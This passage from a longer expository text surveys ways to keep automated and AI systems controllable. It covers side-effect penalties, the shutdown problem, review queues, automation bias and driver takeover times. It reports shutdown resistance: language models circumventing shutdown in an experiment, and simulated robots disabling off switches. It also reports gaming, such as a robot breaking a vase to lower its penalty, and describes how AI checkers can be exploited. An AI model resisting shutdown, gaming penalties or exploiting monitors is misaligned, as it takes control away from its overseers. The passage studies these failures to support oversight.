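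Krakovna and colleagues propose *relative reachability*, which measures how much harder it has become, on average, to reach each possible state of the world. Turner and colleagues use *attainable utility*, which measures how much an action changes the machine's ability to achieve a set of other goals. These goals need not resemble what people want. In a test where a robot could push a crate into a corner permanently, using five randomly generated goals was enough to prevent it, since a stuck crate gets in the way of many goals. Both measures roughly estimate how reversible an action is and how far its effects extend.

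The choice of baseline is harder. The two papers compare three:

- The *starting state* is the world as it was when the machine began work.
- The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be now if the machine had never done anything.
- The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the world as it would be if the machine had skipped only its latest action.

The starting state is a poor baseline when the world is also changing for reasons other than the agent's actions. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so it moves the world away from the starting state. With the starting state as the baseline and either of the two measures above, the simulated robot took the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it. A repair program with the same penalty might block customers' new orders because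 they change the database.

The inaction baseline removes this problem, since the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it can reward a machine for undoing its own good work. In another simulation, the robot earned 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before it fell. Without the robot, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counted as a deviation. If the penalty is one point per step and 15 steps remain, the robot loses 15 points by leaving the vase safe, but might lose only 2 or 3 by putting it back on the belt and letting it break. It keeps the 50 points either way, so it scores higher by putting the vase back, and several versions of the penalty produced this behaviour. Similarly, repair software could rescue a file from a failing disk, collect its reward and then delete the file.

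Stepwise inaction avoids this because it penalizes each action only once. After the robot takes the vase off the belt, the next comparison starts with the vase already safe. The designer must still account for delayed effects, since a vase placed on a moving belt stays intact for the first few steps. Both papers therefore compare two simulated futures, one in which the robot acts and one in which it doesn't.

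The stepwise baseline fails for a car on a winding road, which crashes if it does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the penalty would then ignore coffee spilled inside the car, because the crash would have spilled it too. The penalty would also ignore more serious damage that the crash would have caused. Doing nothing is a sensible baseline only if it leaves the system in a safe state. Krakovna and colleagues suggest "following the road" as a better baseline for the car, but they know of no easy way to define such a baseline for every task.

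A designer must also choose whether to penalise all changes or only losses. Turner and colleagues penalise all changes, because avoiding shutdown increases a machine's ability to pursue its goals, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. They tested seven designs in five small simulated worlds, one of which had an off switch that the robot could disable. Only the full version of their method, which penalised all changes and simulated the future effects of each action, passed all five tests. The robot disabled the switch under the version that penalised only losses and under relative reachability.

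A serious drawback of penalising all changes is that it discourages repairs people want. Restoring a failed server, for example, greatly increases what the system can do, so the penalty counts against it. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that such a penalty can get in the way of desirable change.

The weight on the penalty also matters. In Turner and colleagues' tests, the side effects came back if the weight was too low, and the robot never finished its task if it was too high. They suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the machine becomes useful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the weight during operation, with a statistical guarantee on how often bad outcomes occur in the long run. This is more practical than guessing, but someone still has to define a bad outcome.

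These experiments used tiny grid worlds, where a program can work out every possible state. Exact relative reachability compares all pairs of states, which isn't feasible for a real computer network. The basic version also doesn't distinguish between states people care about and states they don't. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback. This would help the clinic's software distinguish a patient's record from a temporary file, but it brings back the problem of finding out what people want.

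### Priority for a stop command

People could also leave the machine's goals imperfect and rely on being able to stop it. This works only if the machine doesn't learn to avoid being stopped. For example, engineers might interrupt repair software that learns from experience whenever it restarts a payment server during the day. Each interruption reduces the software's reward, so it might learn to restart the server at night, when nobody is watching.

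*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) formally defines a learner that neither avoids nor seeks interruptions. It proves that Q-learning, a standard learning method, already meets this definition, and that another, Sarsa, does after a small change. Sarsa needs the change because it judges an action by what the machine actually did next, including anything an interruption made it do, whereas Q-learning judges an action by the best that could follow it.

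This result deals with learning from past interruptions. A machine that can plan might try to avoid being interrupted even if it never has been, because it can't finish a task once it is off. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks whether designers can build a machine that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems suggesting that this is hard.

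Suppose a machine values staying on at 10 and shutting down at 0, and there is a 50% chance that someone will press the shutdown button. The machine's expected value is 5 if it leaves the button alone. Cutting the chance to 10% would raise that to 9, so the machine would interfere with the button even if it had to give up 3 to do so. If it valued shutting down more than staying on, it would press the button itself. Only a machine that values the two equally has no reason to do either, and a machine that is useful for many tasks will rarely value them equally. *The Shutdown Problem* adds that a more patient machine will give up more to influence the button.

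*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists six assumptions on which Thornley's first theorem depends. Most are standard in decision theory, such as the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The last is more open to doubt. It requires that the machine care only about the results of its actions and not about whether it has tampered with the button.

Thorstad also distinguishes between preferences that depend on a request and preferences that don't. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked. A machine might similarly prefer to stay on, but prefer to shut down once someone tells it to.

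Tests of AI models give some support to both sides. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling them to allow it reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown should take priority over "literally any other instruction" reduced its rate to 2%.

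Thorstad argues that the experiment provides little evidence about whether a machine would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. It involved one harmless task, and most of the resistance that persisted despite clear instructions came from a single model. He adds that researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. This is a fair criticism of the larger claim, but it is still a concern for someone supervising repair software that the command's wording made so much difference, because people write commands in a hurry during a fault.

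Benavoli and colleagues propose a way to give a shutdown command absolute priority. They first consider a fixed bonus for obeying, such as 100 points when each task earns 30. A machine with one task left does better to obey, but a machine with four left could earn 120 points by carrying on. The bonus would have to grow with the number of tasks. An infinite bonus would always be large enough, but all plans that obey the command would then have the same infinite value, and the machine couldn't rank a good plan above a bad one.

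Their solution is a *lexicographic* ranking, which compares options in two steps, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second. The machine first checks whether each option follows the shutdown instruction, and compares how well the options do the task only if they tie on that. No amount of task reward can then outweigh a command to stop. When nobody has given a command, staying on takes priority, so the machine has no reason to shut itself down.

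Benavoli and colleagues recommend building this priority in because a machine might not learn it from examples. People usually want their machines to stay on, so if the examples don't record whether someone had asked for a shutdown, the machine may learn that staying on is always better.

The model starts with a command that the person has already given, so it doesn't address a machine that discourages people from giving one. An absolute rule can also be disastrous when obeying it is dangerous. Benavoli and colleagues respond that switching off an aircraft's autopilot is safe when a qualified pilot is there to take over, and that other systems should enter a fail-safe state, but someone still has to provide the pilot or the safe state. They are right that a stop command is clearer than most moral rules. A machine that gave the same priority to "do not kill" could never drive a car, since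 every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident.

Giving priority to stopping doesn't determine which correction to choose. If nobody has told the clinic's software to shut down, its three options for the full disk tie on the first comparison. The choice then depends on the second comparison, which uses the same uncertain estimates of human preferences as before. A stop command can still interrupt a bad correction, but only within the decision window.

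### Written guidance

Companies that build AI models also describe the behaviour they want in ordinary language and train the models on the description. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (January 2026) sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models. Anthropic uses it in training and treats it as the final authority over its other guidance.

The constitution's position on stopping resembles the proposals that give priority to shutdown. It says Claude should not use illegitimate means to prevent someone with the proper authority from stopping an action or pausing a model. The document applies this even to a model that has good values and is confident that the action is good for humanity, because people can't yet verify whether a model's values and abilities deserve that much trust.

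This answer addresses a weakness in the off-switch game, where a robot that is certain enough will bypass a person who sometimes makes mistakes. The game treats the robot's certainty as reliable, but a supervisor can't, because a model with a sound diagnosis and a model with a false one may both report 99% confidence. The rule gives up some good corrections to protect against those based on false diagnoses, which is worthwhile as long as people have no good way to tell them apart.

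Written guidance can also draw distinctions that are hard to put into a formula. A developer could tell a model to restart a crashed program without asking, but to ask before deleting the only copy of a file. The developer could also tell it to raise any doubts before starting a job that is dangerous to leave half finished, such as moving a database between servers. If the model stops midway, records may be split between the two servers, and neither will work properly. An instruction to stop when in doubt would be harmful at that point, but if the new server turned out to be faulty, so would an instruction always to finish.

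Such instructions leave much of the judgment to the model. To follow the rule about deleting files, it has to determine whether another copy exists. To choose between finishing the move and reversing it, it has to predict both outcomes. A longer document can cover more cases, but its rules may also conflict more often.

A written rule also does not guarantee the behaviour it describes. Anthropic acknowledges in Claude's constitution that training is difficult and that Claude might not always live up to the constitution. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic reports that training a model on examples of good behaviour is often not enough, and that teaching it to explain why some actions are better than others worked better. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well also improved the model's behaviour in tests that looked nothing like the training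 material.

Anthropic also describes a less successful kind of training, which lowered the rate of harmful behaviour in one set of tests but did not improve results on measures it had not targeted. Anthropic considers such training risky because it makes bad behaviour harder to detect without making it much less common. The developers then face the same problem as the chemical plant whose software raised the alarm limit.

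## Models of speed: why oversight falls behind

If nobody can be sure that a machine's goals are right, people can still watch what it does and step in when it goes wrong, but only if they can keep up with it. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people may lose control over their machines because they act too slowly.

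### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand anything a machine does. But understanding may take longer than the machine needs to finish its task, and criticism then comes too late to matter. He gave the example of a driver who hits a wall before they can react to what they see and stop the car.

A working off switch helps only if someone knows when to use it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner could stop it on any day, but unsaleable stock could bankrupt him before he learns he should have stopped it six months earlier. This can happen even if nothing in the factory moves at a computer's pace, because oversight depends on how fast the machine acts compared with how fast people find out what it is doing and understand it.

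Wiener concluded that if a machine acts too quickly and irrevocably for people to intervene, they had better be sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they want. Proposals for matching a machine's goals to human preferences are attempts to meet that condition.

Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, replied later that year in *Science*, which had also published Wiener's article. Wiener had pointed to checkers programs that could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of training, and Samuel had written IBM's. Samuel answered that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, in a passage reproduced by Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or follow from rules the programmer specified.

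This is a good answer to the claim that machines have wills of their own, but Wiener's argument about speed doesn't depend on that claim. The bottle factory does exactly what its owner ordered, and the order ruins him because he learns its effects too late.

Two decades later, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* and pointed to how much computers had contributed to progress. But he also observed that people mainly used computers to store and process information, and that the automatic factory Wiener had imagined was still not fully a reality. The good experience with computers in those decades is therefore weak evidence about machines that act on their own.

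### Latency: what happens before the stop

The simplest model of Wiener's problem is a multiplication:

actions before the stop = actions per second × (seconds to notice + seconds to understand + seconds to intervene)

Suppose repair software is changing five customer records a second when it starts making a mistake. An engineer takes 20 seconds to notice, 90 to understand what is going wrong and 10 to stop the software. In those two minutes, the software changes 600 records. A clerk making the same mistake on one record every 30 seconds would have changed four.

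Even an off switch that worked instantly would help little, because the software would have changed 550 records before anyone used it. Most of the delay comes from understanding the problem, which gets harder when several programs share a job. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain in a report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, that the reasoning behind a decision may then be spread across many AI agents, so that no single log contains all of it.

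Stopping the software can also take longer than pressing a button. If an agent has started other agents to do parts of its work, those agents may keep running after someone shuts down the first one. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown signal pass automatically from each agent to the agents it has started.

The formula counts actions rather than harm. Six hundred wrong phone numbers are only a nuisance if the company has a backup, but a single action could delete the backup. If that action comes first, the decision window closes before anyone notices a problem, so a quicker engineer would make no difference.

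### Throughput: the queue for review

When the software needs approval, it waits for a person, so it can't make 600 changes before anyone responds, but cases pile up. Suppose a team of reviewers works like a single desk that handles 60 cases an hour, one at a time, and that cases arrive at random. The table gives the mean minutes from arrival to decision. A review takes one minute on average in every column, but the columns differ in how much review times vary.

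| Cases arriving per hour | Every case takes one minute | Times vary randomly (exponential distribution) | Nine in ten take 20 seconds, one in ten takes 7 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 54 | 5.5 | 10 | 23.5 |
| 59 | 30.5 | 60 | 148.5 |

In the middle column, the standard textbook case, adding five cases an hour lengthens the delay from ten minutes to an hour. The team could handle 59 cases an hour if they arrived evenly, but random arrivals come in bunches, and a team with almost no spare capacity takes a long time to clear each bunch.

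If 60 or more cases arrive each hour, the backlog grows without limit. At 70, it grows by about ten cases an hour, so a case that arrives at the end of an eight-hour shift has about 80 others ahead of it and waits 80 minutes.

The figures follow from a formula that Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply to teams that review the work of AI systems:

mean wait before review = u / (1 − u) × (1 + v) / 2 × mean handling time

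Here u is the share of the team's capacity in use, and v measures how much handling times vary (their variance divided by the square of their mean). The three columns use v = 0, 1 and 4. The numbers in the table include one added minute for the review itself.

Because variation matters so much, software can save people time on the average task and still make the queue longer. In an example from Bartolucci and Vivo, people need about an hour to do a task without AI. Checking an AI draft takes them half an hour, but 15% of the drafts contain an error that they miss and that comes back later as extra work. The average time per task falls to 51 minutes. But if a task arrives every two hours on average, their formula gives a mean wait of 33 minutes without AI and 42 minutes with it, because the occasional long repair delays the tasks behind it. The AI shortens the wait only when more than about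 three tasks arrive every four hours, since a team that close to its limit benefits more from any time saved. A false correction that a reviewer approves by mistake would return to the queue in the same way.

A long queue also gives reviewers a reason to check less, because every minute they spend on one case delays the others. Bartolucci and Vivo calculate how risky a draft must be before checking it is worth the delay. When they made risky drafts more common in one calculation, which added to the reviewers' work, the threshold rose from an 11% chance of error to 33%, and the reviewers passed everything below it unread. These percentages depend on assumed costs rather than observations of reviewers. The rise is still a concern for anyone running repair software, because a major outage is likely to bring both more cases and riskier ones.

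An organisation can protect its reviewers by limiting the hours they spend on review. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for governing AI output in fields where errors do great harm, proves that such a cap limits the workload but not the backlog. If demand keeps growing at a steady rate, the backlog stays bounded only if the share of cases that people review falls towards zero. Suppose demand starts at the team's full capacity and doubles every year. The team can then review half the cases after one year and about 3% after five. (How fast demand is really growing is a question for measurement.)

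### Iteration: reviewing a system that has changed

A review can also come too late because the system has changed in the meantime. Suppose software moves an online shop's traffic from server A to server B, and an engineer starts reviewing the move ten minutes later. By then B has become overloaded, and the software has moved the traffic to server C and switched A off for repairs. The engineer correctly decides that the original move was a mistake and sends the traffic back to A, which takes the shop offline.

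A rough model shows how quickly reviews go out of date. Suppose the system changes once a minute, and each change has a 10% chance of making the review wrong. A review that arrives after two minutes has an 81% chance of still applying. After ten minutes the chance is 35%, and after an hour it is about 0.2%. These are the delays in the middle column of the queue table, so when a team is near its limit, its decisions arrive late and most are already out of date.

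Making the software wait for approval solves only part of this problem, because customers, other programs and the fault itself keep changing the system in the meantime. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents recheck their permission when they act, especially after a delay. A similar check on the state of the system would keep outdated approvals from taking effect, but those cases would need another review. If only 35% of approvals are still valid when the software is ready to act, each case needs almost three reviews on average. A team that was coping with 54 cases an hour would then face about 155 reviews an hour, far more than it can handle.

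Halting avoids much of this, for the same reason that it helps with diagnosis: a stopped machine doesn't change while people study it.

### Machines that set each other off

Two automatic responders can also trigger each other with no person involved. Suppose one program adds servers whenever a website slows down, and another moves data around whenever the number of servers changes. Moving data slows the website, so the first program adds more servers, which causes the second to move more data. The website stays slow even though both programs are working as designed.

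Whether the cycle dies out depends on how large each response is compared with the one before. If every response is 90% as large as the last, the cycle fades, and the responses add up to ten times the first. If every response is 110% as large as the last and they come a second apart, the response after a minute is about 300 times as large as the first, unless something limits the growth. An engineer who needs two minutes to understand the problem would be too late to prevent this.

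Tests of each program on its own won't reveal the cycle. Reid and colleagues explain that agents that pass individual safety tests may still fail as a group, often only after interacting for some time. They recommend running the whole system in a sandbox first. They also warn that many agents may respond to the same signal at once without any contact with each other. For example, if fifty companies' repair programs all move traffic from a slow data centre to the same backup, they may overload the backup as well.

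The sociologist Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), called a system *tightly coupled* when one step leads quickly to the next, leaving little time for anyone to intervene. He argued that if the parts of such a system can also interact unexpectedly, serious accidents will eventually happen, even with careful operators.

Paul Scharre, who studies military technology, described a similar danger in *Army of None* (2018). Two countries' autonomous weapons might respond to each other and escalate a clash before either government had decided to fight, much as automated trading contributed to the stock-market crash of May 2010. The scenario is hypothetical, but it shows why interacting machines are harder to control when nobody is in charge of both. A company can slow down both of its own programs, but a country can slow down only its own weapons and may lose the battle if it does.

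Businesses face a milder version of this problem. Reid and colleagues point out that once an organisation's agent makes a binding commitment to another organisation, neither organisation can reverse it alone. They have to negotiate or go to court, which takes far longer than the agents took to make the deal.

### Ways to keep control of a fast machine

These models show that a person can't reliably judge every action of a fast machine as it happens. People can still oversee the machine by making decisions before or after it acts. Wiener's warning concerned actions that are both fast and irrevocable, so it helps to make them either slower or easier to undo.

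People can set limits in advance, when they have time to think. A rule that software may restart no more than 10% of the servers at once limits how much harm a mistake can do, however fast the software is and even if nobody notices the mistake. Something other than the repair software has to enforce the rule, or the software might remove it, like the plant software that raised its own alarm limit. The rule will delay some good corrections. If a bad update has crashed every server, restarting a tenth of them at a time keeps customers waiting. People also can't set limits on kinds of action they haven't thought of.

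Another option is to cap how fast the software acts, so that it makes fewer mistakes before someone stops it. Suppose the company with the customer records can fix 30 wrong ones by hand, and its engineer needs two minutes to stop the software. The cap would then be one record every four seconds. But a correct repair of 600 records would take 40 minutes instead of two. If the fault does harm worth 2 a minute, as the double charges did on the online shop's ordinary day, the extra 38 minutes do harm worth 76. Closing the shop's checkout cost only 20, so it may be better to halt first and then let the software make its correction slowly.

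A cap can also be based on how much reviewers can handle. Reid and colleagues propose a maximum load for each reviewer. If the load exceeds it, the organisation slows the system down, pauses the less important agents or adds reviewers. Adding reviewers is very effective when demand is steady. For the team that receives 59 cases an hour, doubling its capacity would cut the mean time to a decision from an hour to about a minute. But if demand doubles every year, the team has to double every year too.

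Staging a change keeps the decision window open longer. Suppose software has a repair for 1,000 servers. It repairs 10, waits ten minutes, repairs another 100, waits ten more minutes and then repairs the rest. A mistake that shows up within ten minutes affects 10 servers instead of 1,000. But the original fault lasts 20 minutes longer on most of the servers, and the company has to keep copies of the old versions. A mistake that takes a day to show up will still reach every server. Undoing a change also gets harder once later changes depend on it, and some effects, such as sent emails, are permanent. Reid and colleagues add that reviewers need the authority to stop agents and roll back their actions, because without it they can approve actions but can't intervene.

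When there are too many actions to review, people can review a sample. Suppose software makes 10,000 corrections a day, of which 1% are wrong, and reviewers check a random 5%. At a minute each, the 500 checks take a little over eight hours. The reviewers will find about five of the 100 wrong corrections. If they find five, they can estimate that the error rate is between about 0.3% and 2.3%, which may be enough to decide whether to keep using the software. But they will miss the other 95. If one correction a day is disastrous, about 20 days will pass on average before the sample includes a disastrous one.

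It therefore makes sense to check the most dangerous actions more often. Reid and colleagues suggest leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automatic rules and sending irreversible, unfamiliar or high-impact ones to people. This makes good use of reviewers' time only if the system sorts the actions correctly, because nobody will look at a dangerous action that has been labelled routine. Reid and colleagues also suggest adding known errors to the cases people review, to test whether reviewers still catch them at their normal workload.

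Finally, another machine can do the checking. This is the only one of these remedies that allows every action to be checked without slowing the system much, but the two machines may make the same mistakes. Suppose 1% of corrections are wrong and the checker misses a tenth of the wrong ones. If its misses are independent of the first machine's errors, one correction in 1,000 is wrong and gets through. If half of the errors instead come from something the machines share, such as a broken sensor, and the checker misses all of those and a tenth of the rest, 5.5 in 1,000 get through. Adding a second checker with the same weakness reduces this only to about 5 in 1,000.

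Reid and colleagues warn that AI models that check other AI models can make the same errors as the system they assess or be too ready to agree with it. If developers train the system to score well with the checker, it may learn to exploit the checker's weaknesses. A checker with its own sensors, or one that other developers trained on different data, should share fewer errors with the system, but it costs more to build. Reviewers must also deal with its false alarms, which would add about 200 cases a day if it wrongly flagged 2% of the good corrections.

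## Experiments with people: response time, attention and preferences

The two minutes that the engineer needed to stop faulty repair software was an illustrative figure. Researchers have measured how quickly real people step in, most often using cars that drive themselves until they meet a situation they can't handle and then hand control back to the driver.

### How quickly drivers take over

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined the results of 129 studies, which had 4,556 participants in total. They measured takeover time from the warning, or from the hazard itself if there was no warning, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The studies reported 520 average times for different experimental conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds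 measures variation among these averages, not among individual drivers.

Much of the variation comes from what the experimenters asked people to do. Drivers braked 0.87 seconds after a conspicuous red stop sign appeared in one experiment, but took almost 20 seconds to respond in another that gave them a 60-second countdown. Comparing conditions within the same studies, Zhang and colleagues found that a longer time allowance added 1.35 seconds on average and holding a device such as a phone added 1.33. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over. A driver with time to spare may check the mirrors and adjust the seat first, so a driver who responds slowly might have been able to respond faster.

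Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied drivers who were in no hurry. Their 26 participants either monitored the automation or read a newspaper until the car prompted them to take back control. The newspaper readers were slower and varied more. According to Claims Journal (2017), the times ran from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. The researchers argued that designers should allow for this whole range, because a design based on the average leaves out the slower drivers (University of Southampton, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety*, 2017).

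Cars with the same average takeover time can differ widely in how often their drivers respond too late, as an invented example shows. Suppose takeover times in one car average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 2, and follow a log-normal distribution, a common model for response times with a long tail of slow ones. If the car gives 3 seconds' warning, about 38% of drivers respond too late. With 7 seconds' warning, about 4.5% are late, and with 10 seconds about 1.1%, which is still about 1,100 late responses a day in a fleet with 100,000 daily handovers. If the drivers of another car have the same average but half the standard deviation, only about 0.3% are late with 7 seconds' warning.

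In the studies that Zhang and colleagues collected, conditions with a longer average response time also tended to have a wider spread, so the average gives some information about the slow drivers. But accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. The published averages also leave out participants who never responded, so they make people look quicker than they are.

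Warning every driver much earlier would not solve the problem. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and concluded that giving drivers more time to take over helps up to a point, after which results get worse. A driver may mistake a very early warning for a false alarm and ignore it. They suggest that the car should predict how long its driver will need and add a buffer. The idea is sensible, but they also list 23 influences on takeover time, many of them interrelated, and the prediction has to be right for unusually slow drivers in particular.

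Drivers may also touch the controls before they are in control of the car. In the simulator study *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took about 2 to 5.5 seconds to react to the takeover request, but regaining control after pressing the takeover button took between 0.05 and 21.2 seconds. Zhang and colleagues add that some quick responses are dangerous because the driver brakes or steers too hard.

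*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes real-vehicle tests in which two cars that were about to leave their lane warned the driver 0.56 and 0.47 seconds beforehand. Both times are shorter than the fastest average in the 129 studies. Handing the problem to the driver is pointless with half a second left, so the car has to detect it sooner or deal with it alone.

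Nearly all these takeover times come from simulators, where nobody can get hurt, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers who feel little danger may respond less urgently. But most of the studies also tested people repeatedly. Eriksson and Stanton's drivers received a request every 30 to 45 seconds, whereas a real driver might go months without one. Low danger would lengthen simulator times and practice would shorten them, so no simple correction can convert them into road times. Liang and colleagues mention 1,143 takeovers in cars from four manufacturers, with averages between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds, and note that results from real cars can differ greatly from those in simulators. Comparisons within a simulator, such as the delay from holding a phone, are more likely to apply on the road than exact times are.

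### Watching for rare failures

A driver who takes over can usually see the problem on the road ahead, but an operator in a chemical plant may first have to find out what is wrong. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper on industrial plants and aircraft, argued that automation makes this job harder. Designers automate because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they didn't know how to automate, which are often the hardest.

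Bainbridge cites Norman Mackworth's vigilance studies of 1950 for the claim that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. In Mackworth's best-known test, people watched a pointer move round a dial in equal steps and reported the rare double steps. They missed more of them as time went on. Bainbridge calls the monitor's task "impossible", which is a little strong, because performance declined gradually. But the decline is still serious if the only failure in a month happens in the seventh hour of a shift.

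Bainbridge's first remedy is an audible alarm, so that the operator doesn't have to keep watching. Somebody must still notice when the alarm stops working, and the operator is unlikely to do so if it has worked well for years. Managers sometimes try to keep operators alert by making them write down readings, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control, and the operator must then take over.

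Taking over then requires a picture of what the plant is doing, which takes time to build. Bainbridge describes operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An engineer woken by an alert at three in the morning has had no such preparation, and is in much the same position as an operator who has been in the room all night but has stopped paying attention. For this kind of fault, the 3 seconds from the driving studies are a poor guide to the decision window people need.

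Bainbridge therefore advises that the system should shut down automatically if doing so is simple and cheap. If operators can leave the process alone for several minutes while they work out what is happening, they can shut it down by hand. If it can fail within seconds and without warning, it needs a reliable automatic response, whatever that costs. If engineers can't provide one and failure would have unacceptable consequences, she concludes that nobody should build the plant. She draws on other people's studies and on practice, not on an experiment of her own, but later experiments have tested parts of her argument.

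### Checking a diagnosis that may be wrong

Software can help an operator diagnose a fault by suggesting what it is. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used a simulated spacecraft life-support system to test whether people still notice when the suggestion is wrong. Fifty-six engineering students learned to recognise nine faults, such as a blocked valve or a broken sensor, from tank levels, flow readings and graphs. One group of 14 diagnosed and managed every fault by hand. Three other groups of 14 each had an aid that displayed a diagnosis, and the aids differed in their other functions.

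| What the aid did | Mean time to identify a fault | Time oxygen was out of range | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a diagnosis | 28.3 s | 142.5 s | 6 of 14 |
| Also listed the actions needed | 28.5 s | 137.6 s | 7 of 14 |
| Also carried out the actions once the person approved | 20.9 s | 103.1 s | 5 of 14 |

The experimenters told the students that the aid was reliable but imperfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults correctly in a row and got the next one wrong. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. In the group without an aid, 13 of 14 diagnosed the same fault correctly. Psychologists call this tendency to follow a machine's advice against the evidence *automation bias*.

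Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. Students who caught the error slowed down when the readings didn't fit, while those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than usual. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the students who missed it had looked at the readings without taking them in. In a second experiment, with 88 students, the simulation stopped as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and a questionnaire asked what they had seen. Eleven students accepted it. Six of them hadn't checked everything, four had checked but couldn't correctly recall the readings, and only one knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. An organisation that logs which files a reviewer has opened therefore learns little about whether the reviewer understood them.

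The aid can still be useful. When its diagnosis was correct, students in the first experiment ordered the right repair almost every time, compared with about 91% in the group without an aid. When its diagnosis was wrong, 57% still ordered the right repair. On these figures, the aid improves overall accuracy as long as it is wrong less than about one time in five. But this calculation weights all errors equally, and a rare error may destroy the plant.

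Manzey and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in which pilots received advice about ice on the aircraft. Correct advice improved their decisions, but wrong advice made their decisions worse than if they had received none. Wrong advice did more harm when the aid recommended an action than when it only described the icing. In the life-support experiment, the rate at which people followed a wrong diagnosis didn't differ significantly between the three aids, but each group had only 14 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

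People also sometimes wrongly overrule a machine that performs better than they do. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* summarises a general finding that people with such an aid usually perform somewhere between their own level and the aid's. The case for requiring human approval is therefore strongest when the person has information the machine lacks, and weak when both have the same readings and the machine interprets them better.

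The design of the approval step may also matter. Students with the acting aid could deal with a fault sooner by confirming quickly. They were quicker to accept its diagnosis and, for faults that were hard to verify, skipped more of the checks. In an earlier study of much the same task by Lorenz and colleagues (2002), the most automated aid acted by itself after a fixed interval unless the person vetoed it. Hurrying saved no time, and people spent longer checking than those with a less automated aid. Manzey and colleagues caution that differences in time pressure and practice make this result hard to interpret, but it is still a reason to test whether a short compulsory delay would improve approval.

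Experience of failure had a clearer effect. In the second experiment, half the students saw the aid fail at the start of the session. When it failed at the end, 2 of these 44 students followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not seen it fail before. The early failure also reduced the first group's trust in the aid. Their trust recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they still checked about 97% of the necessary readings throughout the session, compared with 92% in the other group. Both experiments used students and lasted hours, so we can't tell from them whether one early failure would keep a professional alert for a year.

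### Losing the skill to step in

Someone who notices and correctly diagnoses a fault must still be able to deal with it. Bainbridge expected this ability to fade, because physical skills decline without practice and people forget knowledge they don't use. She worried that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators wouldn't have those skills.

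The best-known summary of the experiments is *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey, 2014), a meta-analysis of 18 of them. More automation improved performance and reduced workload while the machine worked, but people coped less well when it failed. They were most likely to do worse after a failure when the automation selected actions as well as analysing information. This distinction is close to the one between software that reports a fault and software that chooses a correction.

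A later study, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), supports the same conclusion. Participants managed simulated air traffic with help from automation that sometimes failed to resolve a conflict between aircraft. Those with the less automated version resolved the missed conflicts faster.

At the end of the life-support experiment, every group had to manage faults by hand. Students who had used an aid identified faults faster than they had at the start, so practice had helped them even though the software had been supplying the diagnoses. But only the groups that had always carried out the repairs themselves had become considerably better at keeping the oxygen stable by hand, while the group whose aid acted for them had got slightly worse. People seem to lose, or never acquire, the skill that the machine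 takes over. For an engineer who approves repairs written by software, that skill would be writing repairs, which they will need when the software's repair fails.

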